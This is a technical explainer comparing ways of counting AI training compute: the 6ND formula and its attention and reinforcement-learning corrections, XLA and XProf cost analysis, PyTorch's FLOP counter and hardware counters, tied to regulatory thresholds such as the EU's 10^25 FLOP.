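# Counting AI training compute: calculated estimates versus hardware counters

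## What an operation count measures and where it can come from

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers held in a format that works like scientific notation. *Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the Perceptron, a 1950s neural network, at 7 × 10^5 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4 at up to 3 × 10^25. These totals matter in law because the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They would matter more under the international limits on training that some people have proposed, because rival states would want to check each other's totals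 without taking a developer's word.

An operation count for a training run comes either from calculating how much arithmetic the training requires or from reading counters on the chips that did it. The two totals can differ simply because their units differ by a factor of two, or for more substantive reasons, so the unit has to be defined first.

### Units and conventions

FLOP is a count of floating-point operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Some papers also use the petaflop-day, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* rounds to 10^20.

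Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. To multiply an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix, a chip computes mn outputs, each a sum of k products, so it performs mkn multiplications and about as many additions. Modern chips combine each multiplication with the addition that follows it into one instruction, the fused multiply-add, and conventions differ on whether to count this as one operation or two. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning, counts 2mkn FLOP for a matrix product, while AIcrowd's *FLOP Counting Model*, which documents a Python library named Flopscope, counts mkn. Multiplying two 256 × 256 matrices therefore counts as 16,777,216 operations in Flopscope and 33,554,432 almost everywhere else.

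A multiply-add can be counted as one operation or two, and either convention works if everyone uses the same one. But chip makers count it as two when they quote peak rates, and Epoch AI warns that some profilers (tools that analyse a program's performance) count it as one. Dividing a profiler's count by a manufacturer's peak can therefore make the chip look half as busy as it was. Regulators could also miss a model trained with 6 × 10^24 multiply-adds if each were counted as one operation, even though the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

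Precision is the number format of an operation. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits per number and FP8 uses eight, and a chip can usually do more operations per second in a shorter format. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by Nvidia researchers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), gives the company's H100 a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and 1,978 trillion in FP8. The usual practice is to count an eight-bit multiplication the same as a sixteen-bit one, even though it is less work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends this, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* likewise applies no adjustment (for some older models it even counts integer operations in place of floating-point ones). Precision therefore doesn't affect a total calculated from a formula, but it does affect one calculated from running time and peak rate. Using the FP8 peak for a run that used FP16, with the same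 utilisation, doubles the result.

The peak also depends on which part of the chip does the arithmetic. Each of an H100's 132 processor blocks has ordinary arithmetic units and tensor units (sold by Nvidia as Tensor Cores), which multiply small tiles of a matrix in a single instruction. Per clock cycle, one block can do 4,096 FP16 FLOP on its tensor units and 256 FP32 FLOP on its ordinary ones. Multiplying the tensor figure by 132 blocks and 1.83 billion cycles per second gives the headline peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The ordinary units handle operations other than matrix multiplication, such as activation functions and normalisation. Pedersen and colleagues cite a finding that matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the FLOP in one encoder layer of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most counts, calculated or measured, leave out everything else because its share is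 so small.

### The forward and backward pass

Training repeats one step many times. In the forward pass, data flows through the model's layers to produce a prediction. In the backward pass, the software calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. The forward pass takes one matrix product. The backward pass takes two, one for the gradient of W, which is used to update the weights, and one for the gradient of X, which is passed back to the previous layer. Each takes as many operations as the forward product, so the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and the full training step about three times as many. In practice, people often just apply this factor of three. *ForgeTrain* (2026), on building training frameworks with AI, sums the forward operations of every operator and multiplies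 by three. A forward pass takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a training step takes roughly 6. This gives the well-known approximation 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The 2:1 ratio is a good rule of thumb. The first layer can skip the input gradient because no layer comes before it, so its ratio is 1:1. Epoch AI found ratios from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on layer type, batch size and depth. Deep convolutional networks trained on large batches were almost always near 2:1.

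Multiplying the forward pass by three can be even less accurate for fine-tuning. LoRA, a common technique, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Training still passes gradients back through the frozen weights but doesn't compute gradients for them, so they take about as much compute as two forward passes instead of the usual three. *ThunderSync* counts operations this way. Multiplying by three would overstate the compute for such a run by nearly half.

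### What the model requires and what the chip executes

*Please Report Your Compute* defines training compute as the operations that computer chips perform, but advises people to estimate it, preferably from the model's architecture. The architecture determines how many operations the mathematics requires, which is a different quantity because the chips may execute more.

Recomputation is the standard example. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but keeping them all takes a lot of memory, so training software often discards some and recomputes them. Padding is another example. If a matrix does not divide evenly into the tiles the software uses, the chip fills the gap with zeros and multiplies those too.

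Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, give each quantity a name. Model FLOP are the operations that one forward and one backward pass require, whatever the implementation. Hardware FLOP are the operations that the hardware actually performs. Each yields a utilisation figure:

MFU = model FLOP per step ÷ (seconds per step × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

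HFU = hardware FLOP per step ÷ (seconds per step × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Their formula for the model FLOP in a step, with matrix multiplications only, is

72BLsh² × (1 + s/6h + v/12hL)

where B is the number of sequences in the batch, L the number of layers, s the sequence length in tokens, h the width of the model and v the size of its vocabulary. One of their test models had the dimensions of GPT-3: 96 layers, a width of 12,288, sequences of 2,048 tokens, a vocabulary of 51,200 and a batch of 64. That works out at 1.411 × 10^17 FLOP. The step took 13.75 seconds on 64 Nvidia A100s, each with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so the MFU was 51.4%. Their software also recomputed part of the attention calculation (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another), which turns s/6h into s/3h, raises the count to 1.449 × 10^17 and gives an HFU of 52.8%.

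Despite the name, the hardware FLOP in that HFU were calculated from the same formula with one term enlarged, not read from a counter on any chip. HFU therefore also omits work that the formula leaves out, including padding.

MFU figures also differ in which operations they count and what time they divide by. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, excluding the input embedding and the core of the attention calculation, which would add about 2%. It reports an MFU of 21% for steady running and 18% averaged over all executed steps, which is lower because the warm-up after each restart was slow. *ThunderSync* divides by the whole duration of an update, including the time its training chips sat idle. For runs on Google's TPU chips, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for language-model infrastructure, divides only by the time in which counted operations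 were active. Multiplying total chip-hours by an MFU of this last kind overestimates the total compute.

The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display is even more misleading, because it is the share of time in which a chip was running anything. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, trained small language models on six kinds of GPU. As they raised the batch size from 1 to 128, MFU climbed from around 1% to between 28% and 44%, while GPU utilisation on the AMD chip stayed at 100%.

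### Two ingredients, five methods

Any total operation count is the number of operations per execution multiplied by the number of executions, or a sum of many such products. The methods differ in where they get these two numbers.

| Method | Source of the cost | Source of the number of executions |
|---|---|---|
| Design formula | The model's dimensions, e.g. 6 FLOP per active parameter per token | Training tokens, from the plan or the developer's report |
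| Static cost analysis | A compiler's estimate for one pass through the compiled graph | Training steps, from the plan or the logs |
| Framework FLOP counter | A formula applied to the shapes of each tensor operation | Tensor operations that the software intercepts during the run |
| Hardware counter | FLOP per instruction or per busy cycle, from the chip's design | Instructions or busy cycles that the chip registers |
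| Chip-hours × peak rate × utilisation | Peak FLOP/s × an assumed or reported utilisation | Number of chips × running time |

The design formula needs the least information. For the original 2017 transformer, Epoch AI calculates that a forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token. Training takes three times as much per token, so 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each bring the total to about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. A compiler such as XLA instead turns the model's code into a compiled graph, a list of operations with the shapes of their tensors. It can calculate an operation count from this graph without running it, but the number of times the graph will run usually has to come from elsewhere.

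Hardware counters come closest to measuring operations directly, but their readings still need converting to FLOP. On Nvidia's older V100, one tensor instruction multiplies two 16 × 16 tiles, which takes 2 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 FLOP. Getting a FLOP total from a count of these instructions means multiplying it by 8,192. Pedersen and colleagues base their measure, overall FLOP utilisation (OFU), on busy cycles and clock speed instead.

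An outsider who knows little beyond the hardware used can estimate training compute from chip-hours. OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, one of its Image GPT models, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI multiplies this by 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and a guessed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. It gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs, and a utilisation of 50% would raise the estimate to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

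Framework counters don't fit neatly into either static methods, which calculate, or runtime methods, which measure. When a program calls an operation, Flopscope computes a weighted operation count from the tensor shapes and checks it against a budget before letting the operation run. The count requires running the program, but a formula determines how much each operation adds, so the chip has no influence on it. AIcrowd presents it as an advantage that a matrix product gets the same count on a laptop and on a server. The formula does rely partly on measurement, since Flopscope gives an exponential 16 times the weight of an addition, a value its developers calibrated with hardware counters on a CPU. *CCL-Bench* also combines calculation with a program run. On TPUs, it adds up FLOP values that XLA attaches to events in the record of a finished run.

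It is more useful to divide these methods by whether the operation count comes from a counter on the chip. Design formulas, static cost analysis and framework counters all give calculated totals, and only hardware counters give a measured one. Chip-hours can give either, depending on who worked out the utilisation and how. The training total in *Planner-R1* (2025), a paper on training AI agents, is calculated, though it is easy to mistake for an estimate from hardware. The paper computes it as MFU × peak rate × number of GPUs × time. The MFU came from VERL, a reinforcement-learning library that had divided its own FLOP counter's result by the same peak rate, number of GPUs and time. Multiplying by those three again returns the library's calculated count, so a match between the two totals would not be a check on either.

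## The case for calculating the total from the model's design

AI developers lean towards formulas. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, compares design formulas with estimates from chip-days in its brief *Measuring Training Compute*. The brief calls the formula approach "more precise and often preferable" but accepts both as valid. It suggests that a firm could start with the rougher hardware estimate and use the result to decide whether a model needs the more precise formula calculation.

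The comparison leaves out counters on the chip, so it doesn't show whether calculation is better than measurement. But the Forum's rules on what to count suggest a reason to prefer calculation over counters too. Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable, so the Forum tells developers to leave it out. A total from the chip includes recomputation, which a formula for the model's own arithmetic leaves out.

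### What 6ND covers and leaves out

The 6ND approximation comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI. The 6 is the sum of two operations per weight per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

The approximation works only if nearly all the arithmetic goes through weights. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, checks this by adding up the matrices in a layer. The same method works for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose dimensions appear in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The feed-forward part of each layer has three matrices of 16,384 × 53,248, totaling 2.62 billion weights, and the attention part has four matrices totaling 0.57 billion. The model's 126 layers hold 402 billion weights, and two tables for its vocabulary of 128,000 tokens add 2.1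 billion each, which accounts for the 405 billion in the name.

One of those tables, the input embedding, requires no arithmetic because the software only looks up a row for each token. Counting it as part of N overstates Llama's compute by about 0.5%. Vocabulary tables make up a bigger share of small models, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring the tables and their FLOP can systematically bias estimates for these models.

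A larger omission is the core of the attention calculation, which has no weights at all. For each token, attention scores every earlier token in the sequence for relevance and then takes an average of their contents, weighted by the scores. Each of these two steps takes d multiply-adds per earlier token, where d is the width of the model, so together they take 4d FLOP. In a sequence of S tokens, a token has about S/2 others before it on average. One layer therefore takes 2Sd FLOP per token in the forward pass and 6Sd once the backward pass is included. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, derives the same term. With L layers, the total is

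training FLOP per token ≈ 6N + 6SdL

A standard transformer has about 12Ld² weights, so the second term is S/(12d) times the first. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because most of their models had a width d far greater than S/12.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares this with a more detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and puts the difference at about 6%.

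Adding the attention term to 6ND gives a total very close to their detailed figure. Meta trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, then on about 800 billion tokens of longer sequences, up to 131,072 tokens each. The attention term adds 4% to 6ND at 8,192 tokens and 67% at 131,072.

| Sequence length | Tokens | 6ND (10^25 FLOP) | Attention term (10^25 FLOP) | Sum (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
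| 8,192 | 14.8 trillion | 3.60 | 0.15 | 3.75 |
| 131,072 | 0.8 trillion | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Total | 15.6 trillion | 3.79 | 0.28 | 4.07 |

The long sequences hold only 5% of the tokens but account for nearly half of the attention term. (The table slightly overstates their share, because Meta raised the length in six stages and the table treats all 800 billion tokens as full-length.)

Erben and colleagues call the difference small and recommend plain 6ND in most cases. That seems reasonable for a legal threshold of 10^25, which Llama exceeds almost fourfold on either figure. But the Forum accepts approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5%. By that industry standard, 6ND was already slightly too inaccurate for a model from 2024.

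The detailed calculation also has two versions, depending on whether it counts attention to later tokens, which a language model has to ignore. The formula from Korthikanti and colleagues counts it, which doubles the attention term and gives Llama about 4.35 × 10^25 FLOP, 15% more than 6ND. Which version better describes the chip's work depends on whether the software skips the ignored half or computes and discards it. Meta also stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence, so the model strictly required less arithmetic than either version counts. Calculating how much less would require the lengths of the documents in the training data.

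### Parameters that work less, or more, than once per token

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in 6ND has to count only the active parameters, those used for a given token, because the formula assumes that each token uses every counted weight exactly once. A layer in such a model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, uses two of its eight experts per token, or 25% of its feed-forward weights, as *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Counting all eight would overstate the feed-forward compute fourfold. More detailed formulas need the same change. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a paper on scaling laws for these models, multiplies the width of one expert by the number of experts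 activated rather than the total number of experts.

For convolutional networks, which mostly process images, two operations per parameter is instead an underestimate, because these networks apply the same small set of weights at many positions. In Epoch AI's example, a layer applies 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 weights at 200 × 200 positions in an image. The layer has only 2,000 weights but uses each one 40,000 times per image, so a forward pass takes 2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP. Two operations per parameter would give 4,000. Epoch AI's more general rule of two operations per connection covers both cases.

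### What a formula offers

A developer can calculate the total before training starts. Meta had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP before it had a final design. It trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, worked out the best model size for each budget, and extrapolated to the full budget. The result was 402 billion parameters, close to the 405 billion it chose. A developer can also project a total from chips and running time, as Erben and colleagues point out, but then it has to guess the utilisation. The formula requires only the training plan, but its result will be wrong if the plan changes.

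Anyone who has the inputs can also repeat the calculation. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, compares a dozen open models this way. For Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens give 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, without access to the chips or their logs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares two training methods on calculated FLOP alone because the researchers had kept no record of how long one of them took.

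Repeating a calculation also exposes mistakes. Epoch AI's guide states the right formula in a table, but its worked convolutional example squares the image's height and width instead of the filter's. The example gets 1.024 × 10^12 FLOP for a layer that takes 1.6 × 10^8, and its total for the training run is about 700 times too high. A reader can find and fix this error because the guide gives every dimension. An outsider would find it much harder to spot a wrong reading from a chip.

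A third advantage is that a formula can count the operations for each technique separately. Erben and colleagues do this for Tülu 405B, an open model that went through a round of preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and running a fixed reference copy of the model takes another 2. With 150 million tokens, that comes to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model. If a rule counts some techniques and excludes others, a developer can add up the operations for only those that count. A chip's utilisation doesn't show which technique the work was for, so a developer relying on hardware counters would have to run the excluded techniques on separate hardware.

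Finally, a formula gives the same total no matter how inefficient the software is. Meta trained Llama on sequences of 8,192 tokens without recomputation. If Meta had needed to repeat every forward pass, the chips would have done about a third more arithmetic to produce the same model. People who want to use compute as a proxy for capability see no reason to count the extra arithmetic.

This holds only for formulas that leave recomputation out, and some include it. For training on very long sequences, Erben and colleagues refer readers to a more detailed formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), by Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues. That formula multiplies the operations in the forward pass by four instead of three, because the paper's software repeated the forward pass. A developer who copied the formula without noticing this would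 overstate compute by a third under the Forum's rules.

### Secret inputs and new architectures

Only people who have the inputs can repeat a calculation, and often only the developer has them. Many companies treat architecture and dataset size as trade secrets, and Erben and colleagues consider them more sensitive than utilisation figures. This is one reason they recommend hardware-based estimates for regulation, despite showing how well 6ND works. In Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of research and training costs, some firms had disclosed too little for a precise estimate. For Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, the 90% confidence interval for compute spending is $5 million to $51 million, although uncertain chip prices account for part of that range.

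Even when everything is disclosed, the formula has to fit the model's architecture. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training thousands of public models, replaces the 6 in 6ND with a constant that ranges from 5 to 8. It uses 6 by default for models like GPT and Llama and 7 for models with a separate encoder and decoder. For the same number of parameters and tokens, a constant of 8 gives a total 60% higher than a constant of 5.

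Attention is changing faster than the rest of the model. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a paper on running AI agents more efficiently, needed separate attention formulas for different models. Two of those models use full attention in only a quarter of their layers. In GLM-5, a lightweight component scores all earlier tokens, but the main attention calculation reads only the 2,048 that score highest. For a 131,072-token sequence, the standard formula would count the average token as reading 65,536 others, 32 times as many. The paper's formulas are for running models, but the same terms would appear in the forward pass of training.

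For more radical designs, it is less clear what the formula should count. BitNet models have one-bit weights and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in 6ND could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model. They base this figure on the energy the operations use, so the resulting total is no longer an operation count. This approach also conflicts with their own advice to count operations equally at every precision.

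Plain 6ND undercounts compute for long sequences, even with ordinary attention. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on Nvidia's training software, puts the core of attention at 10–15% of FLOP for short sequences and 69% at 64,000 tokens. 6ND omits this part, so at 64,000 tokens it would capture less than a third of the total. The undercount is worse for mixture-of-experts models than for Llama because they have few active parameters for their width, so attention takes a larger share. Adding an attention term corrects the undercount, but the developer then has to report sequence lengths as well as parameters and tokens.

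### Reinforcement learning

6ND is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because much of the compute goes into generating text. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating or reading a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2N FLOP.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the compute for GRPO, a common training method. Each token takes 2N FLOPs to generate, 2N to run through a fixed reference model and 6N to train on, for a total of 10N, or 8N without the reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* also gives 10N, but says the total rises to 12N if the software uses a separate forward pass to recompute the probabilities that the model gave its own tokens before the update. Two developers could therefore run the same method on the same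 model and tokens, and one would use 20% more compute because its code includes that extra pass. The 6ND formula alone would miss between a quarter and half of the total in these cases.

Those figures assume that the model trains on every token it generates, but often it doesn't. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning for an agent with 8.19 billion parameters. When all attempts at a task earned the same reward, the software discarded them because the model could learn nothing from comparing them. Generation took 89% of the FLOP and training 11%, so the model read or generated about 24 tokens for every token it trained on. Applying 6ND to the training tokens alone would capture 11% of the total, while applying it to every token read or generated would overstate the total 2.7 times.

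The solution is to keep two token counts. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses

FLOP = 2N × tokens sampled + 6N × tokens trained on

and also charges 2N per token for any failed attempts made in advance to collect correct answers. This is still a simple formula, but D alone is no longer enough, and the number of sampled tokens depends on how the run goes. The total is therefore harder to know beforehand than it is for pre-training, where the developer chooses the number of tokens.

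How much this matters depends on how much of the training is reinforcement learning. In a 2025 article with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI put pre-training at 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. An error in the rest therefore hardly affected the total. But by 2025, compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

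Outsiders who don't know the token counts can estimate compute from chip-hours instead, but chip-hours are also less informative for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Epoch AI's 2026 cost analysis assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. With the latter range, the highest compute estimate for the same chip-hours is four times the lowest.

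## How compilers and training frameworks count operations

A design formula starts from a description of the model, so someone has to pick the right terms for attention, experts and the training method. Software can instead count operations from the program that trains the model. XLA calculates the total before the program runs, while counters in PyTorch and DeepSpeed, two libraries for training models, calculate it during the run without reading hardware counters.

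### A forward pass worked out by hand

This section compares the tools with a known answer for one example, a transformer with 32 layers, a width d of 4,096 and 12d² weights per layer, processing one sequence of S = 4,096 tokens. The example leaves out the model's vocabulary tables.

Each layer has 12 × 4,096² = 2.01 × 10^8 weights. At 2 FLOP per weight per token, the multiplications by these weights take 1.65 × 10^12 FLOP for 4,096 tokens. With full attention, each token attends to all 4,096 tokens, including the later ones, so the two attention products take 4S²d = 2.75 × 10^11 FLOP.

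| | One layer (FLOP) | 32 layers (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight multiplications | 1.65 × 10^12 | 5.28 × 10^13 |
| Attention | 2.75 × 10^11 | 8.80 × 10^12 |
| Total | 1.92 × 10^12 | 6.16 × 10^13 |

Attention accounts for a seventh of the total operations. If the software skips the later tokens, attention takes half as many operations and the total falls to 5.72 × 10^13.

### From a JAX function to an operation count

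JAX is Google's Python library for numerical computing, and XLA is its compiler. According to JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation*, a function goes through three stages before it runs. First, JAX traces the function. Google's *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* explains that this means running the Python code with abstract placeholders instead of data and recording the operations. JAX then translates ("lowers") the record into StableHLO, XLA's input language. Finally, XLA compiles the StableHLO into an optimised program for a particular type of chip, and the user can ask for a cost analysis of the result.

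JAX's documentation demonstrates this with the function 2x + y, for x = 3 and y = 4. The trace contains one multiplication and one addition, and the cost analysis returns 2.0 under the heading "flops". Both inputs are integers, so the program does no floating-point arithmetic. The term "flops" therefore has a looser meaning here than in the definition regulators use.

If the user in the same example fixes x at 7 in advance, JAX treats it as a constant, the multiplication disappears, and the program only adds 14 to y. Someone counting operations from the original formula would still count two instead of one.

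Tracing needs only the shape and number format of each input, so a developer could count the operations in the worked example without loading its 6.4 billion weights or running the model. However, each compiled program works for only one set of input shapes, so a run whose shapes change needs a separate count for each set.

JAX can also estimate a program's cost after lowering but before compilation. Its developers warn in the source code that this estimate ignores compiler optimisations, which "may drastically affect the cost". A program can thus have two calculated totals, one for the operations as written and one for those left after XLA optimises them. The second should be closer to what the chip executes.

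*Cost Models in XLA GPU*, a GitHub post by the XLA developer thomasjoerg, describes how the analysis works. A component called HloCostAnalysis looks up a cost for each operation in the graph and adds up the costs. To predict running time on a GPU, XLA then scales the floating-point operations by the clock cycles each type needs and divides by the number of threads that can work in parallel. It separately estimates the time spent reading and writing memory, takes the longer of the two times and adds the overhead of launching the kernel (a piece of code that the chip runs as a unit). Estimates of training compute need only the operation count, which XLA produces as a step towards predicting time.

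### Loops

The layers of a transformer usually have the same structure, so a developer can write one layer and run it in a loop. The compiled graph depends on how they write that loop. JAX unrolls an ordinary Python loop, so each layer of a 32-layer model appears separately in the graph and the analysis can add them up. JAX's own loop function, `scan`, becomes a single "While" operation, according to JAX's reference documentation. The body of that operation contains one layer, which makes compilation faster because XLA doesn't have to process 32 copies.

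A While operation repeats its body until a condition fails, and a compiler can't always work out in advance how many times that will be. Here the number is fixed at 32. Multiplying the body's operations by 32 gives the right total of 6.16 × 10^13 FLOP, while counting the body once gives 1.92 × 10^12, about 3% of that. The error compounds when loops are nested. If each training step processes its data in eight smaller batches, one after another, and runs the 32 layers for each, counting every loop body once gives 1/256 of the right total.

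Neither JAX's guide to compilation nor thomasjoerg's account of the cost model specifies which rule applies. A developer can find out by compiling the model with 32 layers and again with 64. If the count doubles, the analysis has multiplied by the number of iterations. If it stays the same, the developer has to multiply. This test is worth repeating after every software update, because JAX's developers don't promise that the output will stay the same from one day to the next.

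### Fused and repeated operations

XLA often fuses several operations into one kernel so that the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. The cost analysis still covers the fused operations, but fusion can make some of them run more than once. A matrix multiplication reads its inputs repeatedly, so an operation fused into one of those inputs may run again at each reading. thomasjoerg notes that larger tiles reduce this repetition and expects XLA to keep adjusting tile sizes after it has decided what to fuse. A count based on the fused graph could therefore miss some repeats, although the repeated operations tend to need little compute compared with the matrix multiplication.

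Recomputation adds much more to the count. In the worked example, the forward and backward passes together take about 1.85 × 10^14 FLOP, and repeating the whole forward pass raises this to 2.46 × 10^14. The repeated operations are ordinary operations in the compiled graph, so a static count of that graph includes them. To exclude them, a developer has to identify and subtract them. XLA makes this easier by labelling them in its metadata.

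### Custom kernels

Developers write some kernels by hand for speed, especially for attention, and the XLA compiler handles these as custom calls. OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls* explains that the program describes the outside operation to XLA at compile time and registers its code separately at run time. The compiler therefore has a description of the kernel but no graph of the arithmetic inside it.

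Pallas is JAX's tool for writing such kernels. In a profiling guide for JAX 0.11 and version 2.24 of its profiler, XProf, OpenXLA warns that XLA has no cost model for custom calls on TPUs. XProf's overview therefore reports 0.0 GFLOP/s and 0% use of the chip's matrix unit for a Pallas kernel, even while the kernel is running there. In OpenXLA's example, which uses FlashAttention, a widely used method that computes attention tile by tile, XProf recorded a time of 28.4 milliseconds for ten runs on a TPU v6e but recorded no operation count.

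If the attention kernel in the worked example reports no operations, the total is 5.28 × 10^13 FLOP instead of 6.16 × 10^13, which is 14% too low. The error grows with sequence length. At 131,072 tokens, the longest sequences Meta used for Llama 3.1, the count would miss 84% of the operations in the example model's forward pass.

A developer writing a Pallas kernel can supply the missing number. The function that creates the kernel accepts an optional cost estimate, which is empty by default. For the attention kernel here, the developer would enter 2.75 × 10^11 FLOP per layer. But JAX's reference page gives only the argument's name and type, and OpenXLA's warning about zeros doesn't mention it as a remedy. Filling it in may not correct every total, and nothing in the documentation suggests that XLA checks the developer's figure.

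JAX and XProf both offer ways to look inside the kernel, but each has problems. JAX can run a Pallas kernel in a debugging mode that turns it into ordinary JAX operations. The kernel's code then becomes the body of a `scan`, so the count again depends on how the analysis treats loops. XProf can list the low-level instructions that the compiler generated, with an estimate of the cycles each one takes. For the FlashAttention example, there are about 103,000 instructions. A matrix instruction takes two cycles in BF16 and eight in 32-bit precision. However, the readable version of this listing leaves out the bodies of inner loops, which contain most of an attention kernel's computation.

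More detailed tracing doesn't solve the problem either. When OpenXLA switched it on for the same example on a TPU v6e, the trace became 6.4 times as large and the attention kernel disappeared from the table of operations. Hardware performance counters could help, but OpenXLA supports them only on TPU v7x and later.

A simpler option is to compile a second copy of the model with ordinary attention in place of the custom kernel. The developer doesn't have to run this copy, so its slowness and heavy memory use don't matter. Its count is the full 6.16 × 10^13 FLOP, as long as the analysis handles the loop correctly. But the developer is then counting operations in a program that didn't train the model, which removes part of the reason for using a compiler instead of a formula.

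### What XProf measures

XProf reports how many operations per second each part of a program achieved, which looks like a measurement of the chip's work. But OpenXLA's *HLO Op Stats Tool* explains that the number of operations comes from the compiler's static cost analysis and only the time comes from the profile:

reported FLOP/s = FLOP calculated by the compiler ÷ measured time

If the compiler's count is 14% too low, the rate is also 14% too low, however accurately XProf measures the time. Multiplying the rate by the time returns the compiler's count, the same circularity as in *Planner-R1*.

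The profile does add a useful count of how often each operation ran. XProf's table lists each distinct operation with its number of occurrences, so each operation inside the 32-layer loop should appear with 32 occurrences for one forward pass. Multiplying the operation's FLOP count by 32 gives the right total even if the compiler's summary counts the loop body only once. *CCL-Bench*'s method for TPUs also takes the number of executions from a record of the run. Both methods still rely on the compiler's FLOP count for each execution, so custom kernels still count as zero.

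The same table marks which operations were part of recomputation, so a developer can total them separately. It also has a column that adjusts for precision. A TPU v6e can do twice as many operations per second on eight-bit integers as in BF16, so XProf by default converts rates to their BF16 equivalent. On that scale, two trillion eight-bit operations count as one trillion. The adjusted rate is useful for judging how busy the chip was, but developers who follow the usual practice of counting all precisions equally should use the unadjusted column.

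On GPUs, one XLA operation may also need several kernels, and one kernel may carry out several operations. Anyone comparing the compiler's count with readings for individual kernels would have to group them first.

### PyTorch's counter

PyTorch normally runs each operation as the Python program reaches it, without compiling a complete graph beforehand, so its counter works during the run. *FlopCounterMode* (version 2.14) intercepts each operation and looks up the formula registered for it. If there is one, it adds the result to a running total. The version 2.6 source code, *flop_counter.py*, shows that the counter replaces every tensor with its shape before it calls the formula. An operation on a matrix full of zeros therefore gets the same count as one on any other matrix of that size.

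PyTorch's FLOP counter has formulas for several kinds of matrix multiplication and for convolution. It also appears to have them for PyTorch's built-in attention kernels, since its tests in *test_flop_counter.py* check whether the machine supports three of these kernels. An operation without a formula counts as zero unless PyTorch breaks it down into operations that have one. For example, in a function with a matrix multiplication and an activation, the counter would count the multiplication correctly and the activation as zero.

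Developers can also run the backward pass under the counter, which then counts the operations that occur instead of multiplying the forward pass's count by three. For LoRA, the counter therefore correctly leaves out the gradients for the frozen weights. It also includes any recomputation, because it intercepts the repeated operations.

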